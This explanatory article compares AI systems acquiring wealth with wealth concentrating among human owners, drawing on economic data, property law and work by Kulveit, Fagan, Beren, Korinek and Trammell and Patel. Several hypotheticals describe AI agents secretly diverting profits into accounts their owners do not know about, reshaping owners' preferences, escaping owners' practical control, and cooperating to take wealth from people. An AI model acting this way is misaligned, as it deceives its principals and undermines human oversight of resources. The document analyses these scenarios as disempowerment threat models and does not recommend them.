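# Wealth and resource acquisition by AI systems, compared with concentration among humans

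## What it means for AI systems to acquire wealth

AI systems acquire wealth when resources pass to them from people, either because an AI system becomes the legal owner of something or because it gains practical control over what happens to it. An older worry about automation is concentration among humans, in which machines make a small number of people very rich. In both cases, most people earn less from work and machines produce more of what the economy sells, but the two differ in who receives the proceeds and who decides how to use them.

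AI agents have made wealth acquisition by AI systems a practical question. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or contracts. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) uses the example of planning a birthday party, where a chatbot lists things to consider, while an agent picks the theme, draws up the guest list and shops for the presents. Developers have larger tasks in mind. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) quotes one proposed by the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent must make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. To do this, an agent has to hold, spend and earn money.

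### Where income comes from now

People get money by working, by owning things that bring in an income, or from the state. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, January 2026* (2026), US personal income ran at an annual rate of $26.7 trillion. Pay for work, including what employers put into pensions and insurance, came to about 60% of that. Interest and dividends came to 16%, the income of people who run their own businesses to 8%, and rent to 4%. Transfers, mostly Social Security and public health insurance, added 19%. (The total exceeds 100% because the Bureau then subtracts social insurance contributions, worth about 8%.)

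Labour income makes up most of what the average US household receives in every fifth of the income distribution, including the richest, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026). Assets matter much more within the top 1%.

When a machine takes over a job, the money from customers that used to pay the worker's wage goes to the machine's owner, minus running costs and any price cuts due to competition. A worker who owned enough of the machine would lose little income, but very few people own that much. According to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), a Federal Reserve data series, the poorer half of US households held 1.1% of shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026. CBS News reported that the richest 1% held 31.7% of all household wealth in late 2025, roughly as much as the bottom 90% combined.

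Transfers could make up the loss, but the present system depends partly on wages, since workers and employers pay about $2.1 trillion a year in social insurance contributions. Unemployment insurance, which supports people who lose a job, came to $37 billion in January's figures, under 1% of all transfers. It would grow in a slump, but it is a small base from which to replace $16 trillion of pay. The question of job losses therefore soon leads to the question of who owns the machines.

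### Labour, capital and the capital share

Economists use "labour" to mean the work people do for pay. Capital is what people own that helps to produce things or brings in an income, such as factories, software, land, patents, and company shares. An AI system that a firm owns counts as capital, even if its work closely resembles a clerk's.

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) counts wages and benefits as labour's portion and uses "capital" as shorthand for profits, dividends, rents and interest.

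Estimates of how income is split between labour and capital differ widely. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labour share of US nonfarm business output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, argue in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* that much of the other 47% never reaches an owner, although commentators often treat all of it as capital's share. Using the national accounts, they calculate that nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income only replaces worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and almost 10 cents more goes to taxes on production, imports and company profits. Without those items, capital gets between 22.6% and 31.7% of net income, depending on whether business owners' earnings count as pay for their work or as a return on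 their investment.

The correction changes the level much more than the recent trend. In DiSalvo and York's own figures, income that clearly belongs to capital rose from 17% of net income in 2000 to 22.6% in 2026. The largest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before the release of AI tools, so most of the rise must have other causes. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, lists the possible causes economists usually discuss: earlier technological change, the growth of "superstar" firms, and wider margins between prices and costs.

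### Title, control and benefit

In everyday speech, "owning" something combines having a legal claim to it, making decisions about it, and profiting from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the example of Jennifer, who owns a steel factory. She may close it or keep it open as she pleases, whatever the effect on the town, and she can call the police to remove workers who occupy it. She also keeps the profit.

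Lawyers have long separated the elements of ownership. One influential account treats it as a bundle of separate rights. *Ownership and Possession* quotes a list by the legal scholar Tony Honoré in which the right to manage a thing and the right to its income are separate items. Some theorists instead see ownership as a single relation between a person and a thing, but on either account an owner can let somebody else run the property. The arguments about AI require the following distinctions.

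Legal title to an asset is ownership that a court would recognise. It normally gives the owner the freedom to use the asset, the right to exclude others from it, and the powers to let others use it and to transfer it.

Effective control is the power to decide in practice how to use an asset, regardless of who holds title to it. The best evidence of who has control is what happens when the owner and the manager disagree. An owner who has not given an order in a year still has control if the manager would obey one tomorrow. But if the order would fail, because nobody could carry it out or because the manager could get around it, the owner has lost control.

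Spending benefits whoever's needs or wants it finally serves. We can ask whether it benefits a machine without assuming that the machine enjoys anything. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a Darden School of Business article from about 2019, the economist Anton Korinek points out that humans consume food and machines absorb electricity, and that "the basic economic function is the same." A company that buys electricity for its servers in order to pay dividends is ultimately spending for people. If the servers earn money only to buy more servers, the only people who benefit are the suppliers.

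Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case, modelled by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can produce either goods for humans or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines multiply too fast, and the market cannot perfectly distinguish them from sound ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends on the market's failure to identify every mutant, so it is hardly a forecast. But the machines in the model are a factor of production, like tractors, so people can lose the benefits of an economy even if no machine legally owns anything.

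Under the definition used here, AI systems acquire wealth only if title to it or control of it passes to them. Who benefits is not part of the definition, though it greatly affects how much people lose.

### One trading firm under four arrangements

Take a small firm that trades shares. An investor, Ruth, has put $20 million into it, and it earns $2 million a year. (Strictly, a company holds the portfolio and Ruth holds the company; for simplicity the table credits her with both.)

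| Arrangement | Title | Control | Benefit | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth owns and directs the firm | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth | Concentration among people, if owners like her gain a growing share of wealth |
| Ruth owns it, an AI agent makes every decision | Ruth | The agent, once Ruth can no longer overrule it | Ruth | Concentration among people on the same condition; AI acquisition too, once control has gone |
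| A company with no human shareholders holds it | The company | The agent that runs the company | Whoever the company's rules name, possibly no one | AI acquisition |
| The agent holds funds that Ruth does not know about | Probably Ruth | The agent, until she finds out | Whatever the agent spends the money on | AI acquisition, through control alone |

Ruth may still use a lot of AI when she directs the firm herself. Perhaps software now does the work of a dozen traders, and the money that used to pay them is now her profit. No AI system has acquired anything in this case. If the same thing happens at many firms whose owners were already rich, wealth concentrates among people in a familiar way.

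Company owners have always delegated to managers, who can respond to events that nobody foresaw, so handing every decision to an agent is a smaller change than it sounds. Fagan notes that no corporation today eliminates managerial discretion, but expects human oversight to decline as software improves. A director's job could shrink to checking that the software still outperforms people, much as no one now expects an accountant to verify a pocket calculator by hand. Ruth can easily overrule her agent in the first month, but after five years she may have no staff who understand the firm's positions, and every intervention may lose money. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), which considers leaving property in an AI system's care, warns that the line between managing another's property and holding one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice." The distinction can survive if Ruth is able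 to withdraw her $20 million at a day's notice, because she then keeps the most important decision. Otherwise, control has passed to the agent while the profits continue to make her richer, and AI acquisition and concentration among people are happening in the same firm.

Fagan describes a way to create a company without human shareholders. A person forms a limited liability company, writes into its operating agreement that it must do what a piece of software specifies, and then withdraws as a member. It is uncertain how long the law would let such a company last. If it did last, the company would hold title to the resources and the agent would run the company. Nobody, including the agent, would own the company, but humans would no longer control its resources.

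Fagan cites the economist Tyler Cowen's worry that people might program an AI to do their bidding, renounce ownership of it, and enjoy its services tax-free. If Ruth did that, her firm would formally belong to no one, but she would keep the benefit and, as long as the programming held, the control. The firm would in effect be a rich person's tax shelter, and so a case of wealth concentration among people.

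Fagan examines hidden funds through an invented case in which a company called Parent, Inc. tells its software, Orphan AI, to generate profit. The software finds unfiled inventions that would link existing patents. Without Parent's knowledge, it sets up a business that sells medical diagnostic software based on them, and keeps the proceeds. In Ruth's case, the equivalent would be an agent that moves a small part of each gain into an account she has never seen. Fagan argues that the parent company owns the offshoot under the doctrine of accession, the rule that the owner of a cow also owns its calf, and that the company can take control once it learns what has happened, provided it has access to the code. The argument is by analogy, since nobody has yet litigated such a case. If it is right, Ruth has title to money she cannot spend because she does not know it exists, and the agent's acquisition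 lasts only until she finds the account. If the trail back to her disappeared, Fagan would give title to the first person who gained access to the funds and took custody of them, not to the agent.

### Unemployment, inequality and loss of control

Lost jobs, extreme inequality and human powerlessness can each occur without the others. People discussing AI and wealth often treat them as stages of one process, which they may turn out to be.

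Inequality has already grown without mass unemployment. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the top 1% of US households doubled their share of income before transfers and taxes between 1979 and 2022, from 9% to 18%, while most households continued to live mainly from their work. The reverse is also conceivable. A country where machines do nearly everything and each citizen holds an equal stake in the fund that owns them would have few jobs and little inequality. If AI agents managed that fund and citizens lost the ability to overrule them, everyone would receive the same dividend as before, but people would no longer decide what the country builds. People could also lose control while everyone still had a job, if AI agents ran the pension funds and the pension funds directed the companies.

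Income statistics would not reliably show which of these was happening. The trading firm's profit counts as capital income whether Ruth runs the firm, an agent runs it for her, or an ownerless company holds it, so the capital share could rise by the same amount in each case. Poverty figures have the same weakness. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz considered two futures, one in which the wealthiest humans use technology to make themselves superhumanly intelligent and another in which autonomous machines run an economy that doesn't need humans. Most people fall below subsistence in both futures, but only the first leaves any humans holding the resources.

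### Four views of what comes next

The first view is that ordinary market competition will transfer resources to AI systems, along with much of people's influence over the economy, the state and culture. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. The second view is that humans will remain the owners, and the danger is that very few of them will own almost everything. The third view, represented by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, is that the law should allow AI systems to own property. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites their work alongside Kulveit's. The fourth view is that human work will keep its value and most people will go on earning a living from it.

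## The view that markets will pass resources to AI systems

In the first of the four views, AI systems eventually come to own or direct most of the world's resources without theft or rebellion, as firms buy AI because it costs less than staff and investors put their money where returns are highest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this view. It argues that economies, states and cultures have broadly served people because none of them could run without people, and that this reason disappears once machines can replace people. Its chapter on the economy covers wages and delegation in detail but only briefly discusses how AI systems would come to hold wealth, a gap other writers have tried to fill.

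The combined argument has four premises:

- AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work, including managing assets.
- Owners who leave more decisions to AI systems do better than owners who leave fewer.
- AI systems come to hold, or at least direct, what they earn.
- AI systems reinvest more of their income than people do.

If all four premises hold for long enough, the human share of wealth shrinks even though every transaction is voluntary. The premise that AI systems own what they earn has the weakest support, because a machine's profits ordinarily belong to its owner.

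### Work and wages

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the present economy with a cup of coffee. Farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply it mostly to earn a living, and the customer can pay for it mainly because the customer works too. US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and by their figures, pay for work has been about 60% of GDP for more than a century. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics series quoted earlier gives a lower share for pay.) The economy produces what people want without anyone planning it because people do most of the buying, with money they earn by doing most of the work. If AI does the work instead, people no longer earn that money.

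Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI both to calculate and to judge when a calculation is useful, which would leave people fewer tasks to move to. In their simplified scenario, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks, so a period of rising pay would not be good evidence against their view.

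The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out the long-run result if computing power can do all economically valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does, and labour's share of national income tends to zero as computing grows. People might still do some jobs, and their pay need not fall to zero, but total income would grow much faster. The result assumes that machines can do all this work, so it isn't evidence that they will be able to.

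Even if they do, the gains go to the machines' owners rather than to the AI systems themselves. The argument so far therefore supports concentration of wealth among people just as well as acquisition of wealth by AI systems.

### Handing over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind firms that give AI systems real authority over investments, suppliers and hiring. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers face minimum wages, safety rules and social insurance contributions for their staff, but few equivalents for AI. Once people expect machines to take over a task, fewer learn it, which makes the task harder to return to humans.

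Suppose that Ruth, the investor whose trading firm appeared earlier, approves every trade herself, while a rival lets its agent trade immediately. If this lowers her annual return from 10% to 9%, a rival that started at the same size will be almost a third larger than her firm after 30 years. If she had outside investors, they would probably leave well before then.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the paper should also have stated the assumption that people will increasingly set up AI systems to run without an owner's day-to-day control, because this is more efficient and those who refuse will lose to those who don't. In his account, the systems need not disobey anyone or conspire with each other. Mowshowitz is replying to Tyler Cowen, who, as Mowshowitz reads him, assumed that humans will own every AI and therefore control it.

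Mowshowitz's competitive argument applies much more strongly to routine human approval than to the power to step in. Checking every trade is expensive, whereas a right to withdraw the money costs very little in years when nobody uses it. A firm could delegate everything to AI and keep that right without falling behind. The better reason to expect the right to weaken is that owners may no longer know when to use it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

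Ordinary shareholders offer some precedent for owning assets without controlling them. In a 2024 essay, the AI writer Beren notes that managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and that an investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. Ownership then mostly protects investors against the worst abuses. Beren expects AI-run companies to widen this gap in knowledge, so that people lose practical control long before they lose legal ownership. The comparison is fair for control, but inattentive shareholders today still receive their dividends.

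An AI system that is supposed to obey its owner can also change what the owner wants. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026) compares people dealing with far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old dealing with parents. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) The child has preferences, but the parents can usually change them, often just by pointing out consequences. This is a problem for the test of control given earlier, which depends on what happens when owner and manager disagree, because Ruth may never disagree with an agent that can reliably change her mind.

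### Why an AI system would keep its earnings

By default, the owner of an AI agent can keep what the agent earns, just as a farmer keeps the wheat that a combine harvester brings in. There must be some further reason for AI systems to accumulate wealth themselves.

People might give resources to AI systems. Mowshowitz thinks that many humans will deliberately make AI systems autonomous, whether or not any system escapes. Owners could transfer wealth to such systems through the ownerless company that Fagan describes. Such gifts seem plausible on a small scale, since people already leave fortunes to foundations and occasionally to pets. It is harder to see why most owners would give away assets that they could keep collecting income from.

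Beren argues instead that wealth passes to AI systems even though its owners want to keep it. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landed aristocracy owned nearly all the capital and ran the political system. Factories, railways and canals needed enormous investment, so landowners should have been ideally placed to own the new economy. But over the next one or two centuries they became minor players, in many countries without violence.

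Beren offers several reasons why landowners fell behind industrialists. The new capital took forms that landowners didn't understand. Spreading their money across the whole economy would not have saved them, because much of the growth came from new firms that financed themselves out of their own profits and never offered outsiders a large stake. Landowners also could not charge each tenant the most that tenant would pay. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield to a farmer and could set the rent to take nearly all of it. Suppose that amount is $10,000 a year, and a factory on the same field would earn $50,000 after its other costs. The landlord doesn't know this and competes with other landlords, so the industrialist rents the field for a little over $10,000 and keeps almost $40,000. Beren argues that AI agents that buy land, computing power or finance from people would keep a surplus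 in the same way and compound it.

The analogy is seriously weakened by the fact that industrialists were people, and the law let them keep their profits. If the landlord had owned the industrialist, as a firm owns its software, the landlord's ignorance about factories would have mattered much less, because the $40,000 would have been the landlord's anyway. The leakage Beren describes requires AI agents that already trade on their own account. Beren accepts this, and concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to build such agents instead of ones that follow human wishes, but expects them to arise through mistakes, hostile people, or a slow extension of autonomy.

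Beren also claims that people must capture 100% of new value to keep their position, since even a 1% loss in each round of growth compounds. The loss would compound slowly. At 1% a round, people would still hold half of everything after 69 rounds. Beren expects dilution within "a few 'economic generations'" because incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, but the newcomers who capture the rest today are other people. The calculation also assumes that AI systems return nothing to people. If they passed 9% of their holdings to people in every round, through rent, taxes or owners' claims, the human share would settle at 90%, even though people never captured all new value.

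A third mechanism works through the market for machines. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) uses the model of self-copying machines mentioned earlier to show how buyers could end up with machines that work to multiply themselves, even though no buyer wants this. If buyers can read each machine's software perfectly, a machine that makes too many copies of itself sells at a low price, firms use it less, and it dies out.

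Suppose buyers see only a noisy signal of how a machine performs. Software that differs very slightly from the good version multiplies slightly faster and is almost impossible to tell apart from it. Making the difference ten times smaller reduces the advantage in multiplying about tenfold but reduces the market's penalty roughly a hundredfold. So however good the signal is, some deviation is small enough to spread. These small deviations accumulate until human consumption reaches zero, even though people own every firm and all the electricity.

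The model gives people no defence except prices. It leaves out the possibility that someone will recall a bad machine, audit a supplier or redesign the software after noticing that consumption has dropped. *The Selfish Machine* makes a similar objection to evolutionary arguments about AI in general. People with foresight choose which systems to keep, and may choose docile and obedient ones, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfishness. The paper accepts that AI systems would be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision. An AI system's hold on its earnings is therefore precarious as long as people can still correct bad market outcomes after they occur.

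### Reinvestment and the growth gap

Korinek's picture of machines as economic agents, which the Darden School of Business article presents for general readers, goes back to a set of conference slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018). Korinek drops the usual distinction between people, who consume, and machines, which people invest in. In his model, both absorb resources and contribute to production. Total output depends on human labour, machine labour, and a factor in fixed supply, such as land or energy. The resources absorbed by humans and machines must add up to that output.

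According to Korinek, machines could gain command over resources within a system of property rights by being more productive or by having "greater patience". A patient investor spends little now in order to have more later. People spend money on food, housing and children, and they eventually die. An AI system must pay for electricity and hardware, but it does not need to spend its savings on retirement.

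Darden cites the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018 as an example of resources already going to machines. That spending would count as acquisition by AI systems only if the companies' human owners could no longer decide what the server farms were used for.

Take the premise about earnings as granted, and let AI wealth grow at a rate *a* and human wealth at a rate *h*. The ratio between them then grows at the difference:

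AI wealth ÷ human wealth after *t* years = (starting ratio) × e^((*a* − *h*)*t*)

If AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, the ratio of their wealth to human wealth is 1 to 99. They hold half of all wealth when that ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(99) ÷ (*a* − *h*) years. This is about 153 years if *a* exceeds *h* by three percentage points, and about 23 years if it does so by 20 points.

| Years | AI share with a 3-point gap | AI share with a 20-point gap |
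|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 7% |
| 23 | 2% | 50% |
| 50 | 4% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 17% | Over 99% |
| 153 | 50% | Over 99% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either growth rate and the 1% starting point is also an assumption. Starting from 0.01% would only double the wait. The size of the gap between the growth rates and whether it lasts both matter far more than the starting point.

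AI systems' wealth could grow three percentage points a year faster than people's even if AI systems were no better at investing. If everyone earns 6% a year, and AI systems reinvest all their returns while people spend half of theirs, AI wealth grows at 6% a year and human wealth at 3%. A 20-point gap in growth rates is much harder to explain, because it would require investments that AI systems can make for themselves but not for human clients. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks the best returns will go to AI systems that someone has instructed to earn them. That may be so, but a human owner can give the same instruction and keep the proceeds.

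Differences in reinvestment also concentrate wealth among people. If one family spends 1% of its wealth a year and another spends 5%, the first family's wealth grows faster, and over a century the thriftiest families come to hold most of what people own. The average growth rate of human wealth then rises towards theirs, which narrows the gap with AI systems. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect roughly this, with patient human investors ending up with nearly everything. Likewise, AI systems that spend freely accumulate little wealth, so the most frugal AI systems end up competing with the most frugal families. It isn't obvious that the families would lose if they hired equally good AI systems.

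### A trading model

Growth rates leave out what happens to money after someone spends it. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) models this with two people, one AI and a single unit of wealth. Only the holder of the unit can buy anything. The holder spends it and receives a benefit, and the seller becomes the new holder. The AI can also spend the unit on its own services, so it gets the benefit and keeps the money.

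| Who spends the unit | Benefit from buying from the AI | Benefit from buying from a person |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 100 | 5 |
| Second person | 80 | 100 |
| AI | 1,000 (its own services) | 30 |

The AI always buys from itself, because that gets it 1,000 rather than 30 and it keeps the money. If the first person buys from the AI, that person gets 100 once and nothing after that. If the two people trade with each other, the first person gets only 5, but the money comes back every two steps and brings another 5 each time.

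The value of that stream depends on patience. Let γ be the value today of a benefit of 1 that arrives one step later. The first person's stream is worth 5 + 5γ² + 5γ⁴ + …, which equals 5/(1 − γ²). This exceeds 100 only if γ is above about 0.975. At γ = 0.99 the stream is worth about 251 and the first person should avoid the AI. At γ = 0.95 it is worth about 51, so the first person should take the 100 and let the money go. (The second person has no dilemma, since the first person's services are worth more to them than the AI's anyway.)

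If people are patient enough, then, there is an equilibrium in which they trade with each other and the AI gets no human money. An equilibrium means that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. If a step is a month, the required patience is modest, because a γ of 0.975 per month corresponds to a discount rate of about 36% a year. But loyalty is unusually easy in this model, because the first person's money comes straight back. If a thousand people passed the unit round in a ring, with the same benefits of 5 and 100, γ would have to exceed 0.99995. In a large economy, anyone who turns down the better product bears the whole loss, while the money they keep in circulation mostly benefits strangers.

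*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, uses no discounting and measures only the average benefit in the very long run. It finds that, with two traders, neither buys from the other in any equilibrium unless doing so at least doubles each trader's benefit per dollar. To see why, suppose the other trader spends everything with you. If you spend nothing with them, you end up with all the money. If you spend everything with them, you hold half of it on average, so each dollar you spend must bring you at least twice the benefit.

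Cai and colleagues then expand the model to two powerful AI agents and two people, where either AI is a better supplier to everyone than either person. No equilibrium includes trade between the AI agents and the people, because the AI agents have no reason to buy from people, and people who buy from the AI agents run out of money. The AI agents therefore contribute nothing to human welfare, however capable they are.

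These results both support and weaken the argument that markets will pass resources to AI systems. They specify how people could lose their money through voluntary purchases. Yet in the equilibria that the two papers emphasise, people anticipate this and stop buying, so they keep their money but miss the benefits of AI. Both models fix the total amount of money, and Cai and colleagues leave a growing money supply to future work. Neither model has a human owner who receives the AI's revenue, and adding one would put the money back into circulation. The loss of money therefore depends, like the rest of the argument, on the premise that AI systems keep what they earn.

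### Whether human property rights would survive

Everything so far assumes that courts keep enforcing property rights. Kulveit, Mowshowitz and several others think economists take this for granted too easily, and they direct much of their criticism at Trammell and Patel. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz lists what he sees as unstated assumptions in their work: that humans remain the main holders of capital, that they can invest sensibly when machines outthink them, and that the law respects private property without limit, even for someone who owns a galaxy. He agrees that their conclusion is "basic math" if all of this is true.

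Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky asks why superintelligent systems would care about property titles assigned by human law, and compares asserting them to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. In the same post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues that ownership has not reliably survived changes of this size before. Kulveit explains that it might not survive because a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or company, and depends on a state being able and willing to back it. Communist and colonial governments have cancelled such rights many times.

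This is a good reason to doubt that legal ownership alone will protect people for centuries. It does not show that resources will pass to AI systems through ordinary competition, since a machine that ignores the courts is using force. The argument also applies to AI systems' property. While governments still answer to people, a government that can confiscate a person's fortune can confiscate an AI system's more easily, and with fewer voters objecting. Mowshowitz worries about a later stage, in which AI systems hold most of the wealth and cooperate to take the rest from people while respecting each other's claims.

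If markets pass resources to AI systems, how people fare will depend largely on whether they lose political power before or after they lose economic power. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose both together, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less, and companies that gain from replacing workers could spend some of the gain on lobbying. Beren expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and thinks it quite likely that governments will distribute part of the surplus to people who no longer work.

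In the 2026 post, Kulveit also argues more generally that models of the post-AGI economy rely on too many convenient assumptions. If an analysis needs ten of them and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.6%. This figure treats the assumptions as independent, which they probably aren't, since property law is more likely to survive if governments keep control of AI. The same method applies equally to Kulveit's own side, where four premises at 60% each give the argument for AI acquisition about a 13% chance. Neither number is worth much as a forecast, but the exercise is a good reason not to treat either outcome as obvious.

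### Whether rich AI systems would mean powerless people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes if AI systems come to hold most wealth. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps more so than today, but make a dwindling share of economic decisions. This is possible because human wealth can keep growing while AI wealth grows faster. If human wealth grew by 2% a year and AI wealth grew three percentage points faster, human wealth would be about 21 times larger when AI wealth overtook it after 153 years. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming by the usual measures.

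In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) asks whether AI power implies human powerlessness. He writes about systems that actively seek power, but his reasoning also applies to the market argument, which doesn't require that they do. Power can mean the ability to get things done, or the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition. But one party can become more able to get things done without anyone else losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential while everyone else becomes healthier. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gather money and resources concern the ability to get things done, so it is a mistake to conclude directly from them that people must lose.

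Bales distinguishes three losses that people might suffer. AI systems could dominate people by exercising illegitimate power over their actions. They could deprive people of the means to build a decent life. Or they could leave people comfortable but with no say in the direction of civilisation, for example if humanity kept most of Earth's resources while AI systems used the rest of the galaxy. A shrinking share of wealth points most clearly to the third loss, and Bales leaves open whether that loss counts as disempowerment when people can still run a flourishing society of their own.

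Whether people would also lose the means to live depends largely on scarcity. In Korinek's framework, the danger to humanity comes from factors in fixed supply. Machines can design better machines without taking anything from people, but if they bid for land and energy, they can raise the price of food and heating. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to be strongest where AI systems can use a resource more profitably than people can. A person whose income grew by 2% a year could afford less energy each year if its price grew by 5%.

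The outcome also depends on the AI systems' goals. Bales thinks that systems with modest goals would probably leave plenty for people, although a very large number of them might not. Severe outcomes are most plausible for systems whose goals cover long periods and vast scales, so that more resources are always better. He considers the arguments for expecting such goals speculative and the question unsettled, but he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. A market could partly substitute for such goals, because a system told only to maximise profit would never have earned enough. But a person chose that instruction, and as long as the owner can change it, the owner still controls how the profit is spent.

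## The view that wealth will concentrate among human owners

The second view starts from a similar forecast about work, but assumes that people will still own the machines and what they earn. The danger is that very few people will own them. Trammell and Patel (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argue that once capital can truly replace labour, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when that happens, or to their heirs. Within that group, they expect the largest shares to go to those who save the most and invest for the very long run.

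Trammell and Patel base their argument on a theory that they, like most economists, reject as an account of the past. They think full automation would make it true.

### Piketty's claim

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war, strong redistribution or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people and earn higher returns on their savings, so their capital grows faster.

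This process makes the ownership of capital more unequal, but it affects incomes much only if capital earns a large share of national income. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots, which barely affects inequality because carrots bring in so little money. The effect on income inequality therefore depends heavily on whether capital's share of income rises or falls as the rich accumulate capital.

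The usual view is that capital's share of income falls as capital accumulates. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two. As capital becomes plentiful, each unit earns less, while workers become more valuable because each has more tools to use. Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Any one of them can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, and their combined income drops.

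Economists measure how quickly this happens with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which says how easily capital can replace labour. The standard production function with a constant elasticity is:

Y = A × [*a*K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital in production. If capital and labour each earn what one more unit of them would add to output, then:

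capital share ÷ labour share = [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

More capital per worker lowers the capital share when σ is below 1, because the exponent is then negative, and raises it when σ is above 1, because the exponent is then positive.

Suppose capital starts with one third of income and labour with two thirds, so the ratio of capital's share to labour's is 0.5, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio falls to 0.05, which gives capital about 5% of income. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½ and the ratio rises to 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, which gives capital about 61%. The table also shows what happens to wages and to capital owners' total income if technology stays the same.

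| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share after the rise | Wage per worker | Total income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.0 times its old level | 0.2 times its old level |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 61% | 1.7 times | 5.4 times |

Wages rise in all three cases. Even when σ is 2 and labour's share drops from 67% to 39%, workers earn 72% more than before. A collapse in labour's share would therefore mean more inequality, but not necessarily poorer workers.

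### Why most economists think he was wrong about the past

Piketty's account requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, to have been above 1 for centuries. Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, which covered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. For the US at least, the review found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour.

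Other evidence also suggests that production has so far needed both capital and labour. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, even though they have accumulated enormous amounts of capital. Trammell and Patel find this unsurprising if production needs both, just as spending on left shoes keeps pace with spending on right shoes. Inventors also mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is what firms are short of. And the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate. If capital could already grow without more workers, each improvement in technology could have permanently raised that rate.

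Piketty's main evidence comes from Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since. If σ were below 1, this scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share fell. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite a 2014 paper by the economist Matthew Rognlie, who excluded housing, adjusted for depreciation and prices, and found that the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions.

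The case against Piketty is strong for the economy these studies measured, in which nearly every machine needed people to build, run or repair it. It applies much less to machines that need no people. For the same reason, no historical estimate shows that σ will rise above 1. Trammell and Patel expect it to, based on what they think such machines will be able to do.

### What full automation would change

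If robots can build, operate and maintain other robots, a shortage of workers no longer limits what capital can produce. Another robot remains useful even when there are already billions, and the share of income that goes to robot owners rises towards 100%.

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still have jobs, even very highly paid ones, but the economy would not depend on their work.

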